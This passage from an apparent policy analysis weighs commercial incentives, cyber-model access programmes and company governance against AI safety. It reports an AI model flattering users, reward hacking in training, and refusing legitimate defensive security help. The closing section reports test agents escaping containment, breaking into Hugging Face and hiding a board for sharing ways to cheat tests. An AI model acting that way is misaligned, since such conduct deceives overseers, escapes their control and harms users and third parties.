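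Businesses tend to be cautious. A power company that let a faulty AI system disrupt its grid could face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation, and its security staff would be watching for odd behaviour. People in the industry generally expect businesses to be the most lucrative customers. If they are, developers might compete to prove that their models are reliable. But Gertz and Kilcrease doubt that buyers can judge the proof. Developers publish each model's test results in documents called model cards, but write them mainly for other developers. A company may therefore buy a riskier system than it wants, or none at all.

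Consumers ask for less safety and security. They may worry about thieves stealing their personal data, but not about whether their chatbot makes cyberattacks easier. Developers of consumer products earn more when people use them more, so a chatbot's bad behaviour can be profitable if it keeps people using it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, although trials before its release had suggested that people liked it.

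Governments have the most reason to care about catastrophes, because they have to deal with the consequences for everyone. They can also write safety requirements into their contracts, which other buyers may copy. But Gertz and Kilcrease warn that governments may press developers to remove safeguards from models for military or police use.

A developer can also keep a model for its own use, for example to trade shares or to build the next model. No customer then asks about safety, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Gertz and Kilcrease give the example of a biotechnology company whose secret, automated research accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping a model internal does reduce the number of people who could misuse it.

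Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which is the hopeful case, but it uses most of its computing power for training, research and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in also began at an AI developer, during a test.

The number of competitors matters too. Gertz and Kilcrease consider three possibilities:

- **One dominant developer.** It could control access tightly and let safety research keep pace, but society would depend on it so heavily that a government might be unable to regulate it.
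- **Many small developers.** None could hold society to ransom, but dangerous models would be easy to obtain. Each developer would also hesitate to pay for safety measures that its rivals left out.
- **A few large developers.** Customers could switch away from one that abused its position, and a government could bring them all into one room. They might still race.

The paper considers the last of these the most likely. Even then, cheap models could weaken the demand for safety. Gertz and Kilcrease cite an analysis in which open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost about 90% less than comparable closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so buyers who choose by price alone give its developer little reason to build good ones.

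### What safeguards and accidents cost

Safeguards appear to use little computing power. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that they account for 5% to 16% of the compute used to run leading models. Anthropic spends 15 cents of each dollar of sales on serving customers, so if its safeguards fell in that range, they would cost 0.8 to 2.4 cents. This estimate leaves out safety research, staff and delayed releases, for which public figures are much harder to find.

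Lost customers can cost more than the computing. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face fight off the July attack. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. Many other defenders had run into frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In these cases, the developer with weaker safeguards had the commercial advantage.

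There is little evidence so far that accidents cost a developer much. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included the Hugging Face attack. Revenue might have risen further without the attack, and customers on yearly contracts couldn't have left at once. OpenAI's annualised sales then stayed flat through October and November, which could reflect a delayed loss of trust, but competition from cheaper rivals would explain it just as well.

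Investors haven't shown much fear. Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, even though the company warned of existential risk. But shareholders can lose no more than they invest, so their willingness to buy is weak evidence of how large they think the danger is. A developer may not lose as much money as Boeing did from the 737 MAX crashes unless an AI accident kills customers.

### Claude Mythos and the chosen defenders

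The prevention argument should work best in computer security, because the buyers know that attackers are after them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

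Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Five of the eleven supply Anthropic with equipment or computing capacity, or own shares in it. But they also make some of the world's most widely used software, so an impartial official would probably have chosen most of them too.

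In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Companies that own their code fixed many of the flaws found in it. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but doesn't say how many they had repaired.

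Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use for free and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the count that Coopersmith (2026) copied down in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with the one that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
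| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers, so thousands more were still waiting. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports that the outside firms had not confirmed, which may include false alarms.

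In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to take its word for the rest. Anthropic has since published more detail, including coded records that let outsiders check later disclosures against earlier claims. By then it had also dropped its initial confidentiality terms, so partners could publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The patch count is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The security company VulnCheck also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

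Paying customers patched flaws much faster than volunteers who maintain free software. Businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses fixing their own code. A break-in would have hurt them, and they had staff to prevent it. Volunteers who maintain a free program that millions of people use have much less money and no customers to lose.

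Anthropic's support for the project was also better suited to finding flaws than to fixing them. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, but donated $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. If Mythos has the same margin as Anthropic's other sales, honouring $100 million in credits would cost the company about $15 million. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a further $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws. That fund also consists of credits, which can help maintainers write patches but can't be used to hire people to check them.

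### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were than on withholding the model. In April it planned to offer a less restricted model to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it split this programme, called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for ordinary defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

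OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI sold Astra to the public with safeguards and at first gave its full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name these organisations.

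OpenAI says that under its current rules, approved Red customers get fewer refusals from Astra, while most Blue customers get the same safeguards as the public. A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, and no contract or purchase guarantees access.

The public safeguards are better than those on OpenAI's previous model but far from complete. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of improper cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker first.

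### Who decided

The sellers mostly decided who could defend themselves with the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A hospital or small country that did not get access had no right of appeal.

Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Access had resumed by August, when Anthropic extended the cyber functions of Mythos 5 to more defenders.

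Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers of access. An individual researcher with a paid subscription and an identity document can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. That tier includes current Mythos models, with some safeguards still in place. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

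Six months after keeping Mythos from the public, Anthropic was willing to offer its successors to anyone who paid and passed a check. Wider access helps small defenders, whom the first list left out, but each added account is one more that a criminal might steal or obtain with false papers.

### Does selling defence reduce the danger?

Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Both companies now sell protection against attacks that products like theirs make easier. Whether that reduces the danger depends on what would have happened otherwise.

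Giving defenders a head start with a model protects software better than releasing the model to everyone at once. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers can use any that remain once they have an equally capable model. If defenders fix 100 flaws a month and both sides get the model at the same time, the program's exposure is 5,000 flaw-months, where a flaw-month is one flaw open for one month. With a six-month head start, only 400 flaws remain when attackers get the model, and the exposure falls by 84% to 800 flaw-months. If defenders can fix only 20 flaws a month, the same head start reduces the exposure by just 23%.

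Open-source software looks more like the slow case. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, clearing the existing backlog would take almost four years even with no new reports, although some of the reports are false alarms and many of the flaws are minor. Users also have to install each patch. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concludes that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

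The head start is short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI announced Astra's abilities three months later.

It is harder to say whether the public is safer than if Anthropic had never built Mythos. If its rivals would have reached the same point by mid-2027 anyway, defenders gained up to a year to repair old flaws, and building the model and restricting it probably reduced the danger. But if Anthropic's success made its rivals hurry, attackers would get comparable models sooner, while most open-source flaws are still unpatched. Anthropic's prediction supports the first view, but the company has an interest in believing it.

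Private demand also favours defences that protect only the buyer over those that protect everyone. When a company patches a program that it shares with millions of users, they all become safer, whereas a tool that guards only its own network may lead criminals to attack someone else. Customers will pay for both, but a supplier can sell the shared patch only once and can charge every customer separately for the network tool. The supplier also earns more if the danger continues, since demand for its product would fall if few flaws were left. Competition limits this problem, because a seller whose tool left flaws behind would lose customers to one whose tool didn't.

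### Protecting the model from foreign states

Checking customers is of little use if a foreign intelligence service can steal the model's parameters, often called its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security according to the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Attacker's budget |
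|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

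A developer has good commercial reasons to reach the third level. Criminals who stole its model might demand a ransom or sell the model cheaply. Many of the defences that protect a model also protect customers' confidential data, which customers ask about.

The commercial reasons for security are much weaker at the higher levels. If a foreign agency stole a model and used it in secret, the developer would still have its own copy and would lose no customers to the agency. Customers might never hear of the theft, and most of the harm would fall on the people the agency attacked.

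Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft by a state would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $100 billion. A security programme that costs $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. It would prevent $6.3 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $0.3 billion, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it. With the same reduction in risk, the developer would buy the programme only if a theft would cost it more than about $17 billion, which is possible if the thief's country went on to sell a rival service.

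High security also slows a company down. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. A developer has a reason to do the opposite if it wants its researchers to experiment quickly, or if it wants to sell through several cloud companies, as Anthropic does with Mythos. No developer could simply buy the highest level of security, because reaching it would also require new research and probably help from governments.

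When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that the United States attach basic security conditions to its approvals of AI infrastructure, including chips and data centres for foreign buyers. A company then couldn't gain an advantage by guarding its data centres less carefully than its rivals. The conditions would have to go well beyond what customers already demand, because customers have little reason to pay for protection against a theft they may never notice.

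## Company structures meant to limit the pull of profit

A company may still fund a safeguard that customers won't pay for if the people in charge are free to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures that are supposed to give those people this freedom. Whether the structures protect the public depends on who holds power in them and whether anyone can make those people use it.

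### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

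Directors of an ordinary company can delay a dangerous product by arguing that a disaster would hurt shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. But a court may rule against them if they admit that the delay will leave shareholders worse off. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster, had adopted as directors to protect the classified-ads website's community-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court objected that the measure wasn't meant to benefit shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept a loss to shareholders.

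Suppose delaying a release would cost shareholders $3 billion and spare the public $5 billion of expected harm. The law doesn't require directors to count a dollar of harm to the public as equal to a dollar of profit. They meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A court would probably uphold either a delay or a release, so the duty allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it.

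Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price on 1 December, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, so a campaigning investor could afford the stake needed to sue. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue under this law unless they own shares, because the directors owe them no duty. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report or let an outsider check it.

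### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic has added two bodies to this legal form. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would start with a smaller portion of the board and gain its majority over time. The trust doesn't run the business or set its strategy, and it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to act through the directors it chooses.

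The other body is Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. Its single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the vote generally follows that of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the vote through personal shareholdings. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61%.

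This doesn't give the founders control of the board. In September the board had seven seats, one of them vacant, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). On a board of that size, the trust would fill at least four seats and the founders' votes would decide the rest.

Anthropic's employees have a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Most of its business partners' shares have no vote. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but even together they couldn't outvote the founders or remove the directors whom the trust elects.

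Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual independence rules. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and corporate governance committee.

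If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the founders' special share after a further 450 days, without paying for it. The trust would then keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. The board would split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

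### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find that a finished model sometimes hides what it is doing, and they ask for six months to fix it. If a tenth of customers' usage moved to rivals in the meantime, the company would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate. The table shows who could impose the delay or end it.

| Who | Could they impose the delay? | Could they end it? |
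|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, unless the board objects | Yes, unless the board objects |
| Majority of the board | Yes | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only by replacing directors | Only by replacing directors |
| Founders, through their special share | No, but they can change a minority of directors | No, but they can change a minority of directors |
| Employees | Not by an ordinary vote, but they could threaten to leave | Not by an ordinary vote, but they could threaten to leave |
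| Public shareholders | No | No, but they could sell their shares or sue |

If Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to delay a product, investors who object can do very little. The board could overrule him, but most of its members answer to trustees who would not have profited from the lost sales. A shareholder lawsuit would probably fail, because the directors could point to their duty to balance profit against other interests. Investors also can't easily claim that Anthropic misled them, because it told them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

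Delaying the model is harder if Amodei wants to release it. Four directors could order him to wait and replace him if he refused, and the founders couldn't use their special share to remove those four. But the directors would first have to find out about the problem, and they depend largely on Amodei's staff to tell them. They would also have to believe that the company could survive a fight with him.

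If neither Amodei nor the board wants a delay, only the trust could change the outcome from inside the company. Its trustees would have to learn of the danger and replace directors with people who favored a delay, perhaps within weeks. They have no obligation to outsiders to do so.

So the structure protects a chief executive who is cautious from investors much better than it protects the public from one who is not. That is still useful, since the pressure to release AI systems comes partly from investors, but a great deal depends on the character of a few people.

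### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust is a much weaker check on Amodei than its board majority suggests.

The cover of Anthropic's filing neither confirms this nor rules it out. It states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, so there may be exceptions. It also states that employees can vote on certain limited matters, but doesn't list them. Before the filing, Business Standard reported that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Libnanews reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't say who must agree.

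The legal designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They called the trust a modest experiment. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds in an earlier charter, one of which was 85% of the general vote. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

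The founders' 61% would fall well short of an 85% threshold, so under a rule like the old one they would need many outside shareholders to vote with them. A separate vote by employees could remove that obstacle. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible, but the filing's cover and the press accounts don't establish it.

Employees might be a good check on the founders. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they know more about its models than any trustee. But they own shares, so a delay that lowers the share price costs them money. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor considers the trust the best mechanism left for holding AI founders to their mission, but worries that founder control could in effect outweigh it after the listing.

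### OpenAI from nonprofit to public company in waiting

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, because donations couldn't pay for enough computing power. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Like a windfall clause, the cap would have made winning a race to very powerful AI less valuable to investors, but only if OpenAI made extraordinary profits.

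OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary, and the directors had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. He returned as chief executive five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

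The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last because the company could lose its funding and staff. Their complaint was about Altman's honesty with them rather than a dangerous model, so the episode isn't a direct test of whether a board can put safety before profit. Still, a board that dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model would face the same threat.

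Anthropic's customers and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it couldn't. His answer was presumably good for business, but a board that could never dismiss a popular chief executive would be useless as a safeguard.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

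The foundation kept several powers under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. Its safety and security committee can stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

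OpenAI's structure is stricter on paper than Anthropic's. A director at Anthropic may weigh the $3.4 billion cost of a six-month delay against the danger, while a director at OpenAI is supposed to ignore the cost. Two public officials also oversee OpenAI and can go to court, whereas Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside supervisor.

When OpenAI's arrangement took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, so its directors can tell themselves that a profitable release will pay for medical research. Anthropic's trustees have less reason to make that argument because their trust owns almost nothing.

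The agreements may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify them if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI would then, in effect, be asking to trade some protection for a higher valuation.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, tried to stop the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the organization's charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case went on, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. Musk owned a rival AI company, so he stood to gain from a ruling against OpenAI. The attorneys general had more influence on the final terms, because OpenAI had to avoid a legal fight with them in order to restructure.

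### Google and Meta

Google's parent Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, and so was Meta when it built its first AI models. Neither has a body like Anthropic's trust. The founders of DeepMind, the laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Alphabet and Meta both protect their founders from other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's, so they could accept a costly delay without fear of losing a shareholder vote. Anthropic's founders have the same kind of protection as Zuckerberg.

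Protecting founders from shareholder pressure can also work against safety, as it did at Meta. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and Zuckerberg's votes allowed him to ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Anthropic's founders became reckless, they could use their 50.1% of the vote to defeat a shareholder proposal for better safety as easily as one for faster growth.

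Google also had a famous commitment to public benefit, the motto "Don't be evil," when it listed its shares in 2004. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that seven years later, American regulators accused Google of deceiving consumers about their privacy. Google settled that case and another without admitting wrongdoing, and paid a $22.5 million penalty in the second. A motto is much weaker than a trust that can elect directors, but Google's case is a reason to look at how a company behaves several years after its listing, when its original promises have become inconvenient.

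### Whether outsiders should rely on any of this

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

There are good reasons to take him seriously. He and the other founders can't lose a shareholder vote if they stay united, and the company has enough cash to survive a long delay. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Each founder has roughly 240 million shares, so a 10% fall from the listing price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would come from the 20% they plan to keep. They may still care a great deal about how much they can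 give away.

The promise also lets Anthropic decide when it is confident. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing access to its work, but won't slow the general pace of AI development unless the whole industry does. Amodei's promise is consistent with this if Anthropic would hold back a model it considered unsafe but keep building more capable ones as fast as its rivals.

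Sceptics think outsiders should ignore such promises and treat every frontier developer as a company that maximises profit. They argue that building the best models takes enormous sums, and the investors and cloud companies that provide the money expect a return. A developer that gave up too much profit would fall behind, and its staff and computing power would go to a less careful rival. Its leaders can also persuade themselves that almost any profitable decision serves safety, reasoning that a company has to stay at the frontier to influence how others behave. If the structure got in the way, they could rewrite it, as OpenAI did.

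This argument is strongest for a company that needs more money soon. OpenAI has to keep raising capital to cover its losses, so its investors can bargain for changes. Anthropic is in a different position after its listing because it already has the cash and its new shareholders cannot withhold it. But it is still under pressure to grow because of its compute commitments, which no voting arrangement can remove.

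The sceptics are wrong if they mean that all developers will behave alike. Founders who have the power to block a profitable release may sometimes use it, so an engineer choosing an employer has good reason to care which company is more likely to block one.

But the sceptics' assumption is the right one for lawmakers. A rule requiring careful testing adds little burden for a developer that would have done it anyway. If the government relies on the developer's good intentions and they fail, the public has no protection. The founders may also leave or change their minds, and other companies have different founders. Legislators therefore take a much larger risk by treating Anthropic's trust as a substitute for law than by underestimating it.

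### What a working structure would look like

Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation has stopped a release that the company's executives wanted. These structures could still be limiting what the companies release, because an executive who expects the board to refuse a dangerous release may never propose it.

Outsiders could still look for signs that these structures work. The trust could employ its own technical staff rather than rely on executives for information about the models. Anthropic could state plainly who can change the trust's powers and by what vote. The trustees could explain why they chose or removed a director. OpenAI's foundation could appoint more directors who don't also sit on the company's board. A failing structure would probably become easier to amend over time, or its overseers would leave after disagreements and the company would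 replace them with people less interested in AI safety.

Decisions that cost a company a lot of money would be better evidence of its priorities than any of these. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to put safety first or profit first. Suppose also that, when a delay is expensive, a safety-first company would delay a model of doubtful safety 60% of the time and a profit-first company would do so 20% of the time. After seeing one such delay, the outsider should think it 75% likely that the company puts safety first. If the delay was cheap, and the two kinds of company would have chosen it 90% and 80% of the time, the figure should rise only from 50% to 53%.

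The percentages are invented, but they show why the timing of a delay matters. When customers want more computing power than Anthropic can supply, holding back a model costs the company little, and a company that cared only about profit might do the same. A six-month delay would be much harder to explain without the mission if Anthropic had idle computers and was losing customers to OpenAI.

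## What companies did when caution cost them money

In 2026, developers paused training, delayed models and cancelled a release. These decisions are the best evidence available of what developers do when safety conflicts with revenue, though no case from that year matches that test of a six-month delay by a company that is losing customers.

### What would count as evidence

A cautious decision is strong evidence of a company's priorities if it meets three conditions. The decision must have a known cost large enough to matter. The company must make it before any harm becomes public, because afterwards it also has lawsuits, regulators and its reputation to think about. And it must not be a decision the company would have made for profit alone, such as withholding a product that didn't work.

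Few decisions meet all three. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that nobody can pull a model's weights back once they are out, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI acted before the model had harmed anyone, which counts in its favour. But users don't pay the developer to run an open-weight model, so the delay cost OpenAI little revenue.

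### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

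Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor near that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither condition is met when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous and waiting would cost Anthropic the most.

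Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger depends on every developer. It says that if one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes it hard to persuade others to act, and that a single company may be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

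These are serious reasons, but they also suit the company's financial interests. Anthropic conceded that no rival had yet exploited a pause in this way, so it gave up the pledge before anyone had tested it. The change may also have made rivals less careful, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution gives its competitors less reason to hurry.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revision, points out that Anthropic could always rewrite the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments, so the original pledge was weaker than it looked. By its own record, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Outsiders shouldn't rely much on a promise that a company can change when keeping it becomes expensive.

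The revision shows which promises Anthropic was willing to keep. By its own account, the company could afford the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 but doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. This isn't a case of a company choosing revenue over a danger it had found in a particular model. Anthropic replaced the dropped pledge with regular public reports on its models' risks and, in some circumstances, outside reviews of those reports.

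### Anthropic's spring security drive

In the same month, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes much larger steps in April. The company stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

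Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that this drive began around the time Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. Both decisions came before the summer's incidents, so they meet the timing condition better than anything else in the record.

The cost was probably small. If an engineer costs Anthropic $1 million a year (an invented but generous figure), three months of 150 engineers' time comes to about $38 million, or 0.3% of that quarter's revenue. The missing features may have cost more, but revenue still grew 144% in the quarter. Anthropic was short of computing power anyway, so keeping Mythos from the public probably lost it few sales.

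Anthropic also had commercial reasons for most of this work. Mythos would have been very valuable to thieves, and a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product. The company didn't describe the April measures in detail until 31 August, when it had its own incidents to explain and good reason to show how careful it had been.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off many of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face. They also set up a hidden message board where they shared ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests.

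Investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of several versions of more than 1,200 agents for weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on 21 July.

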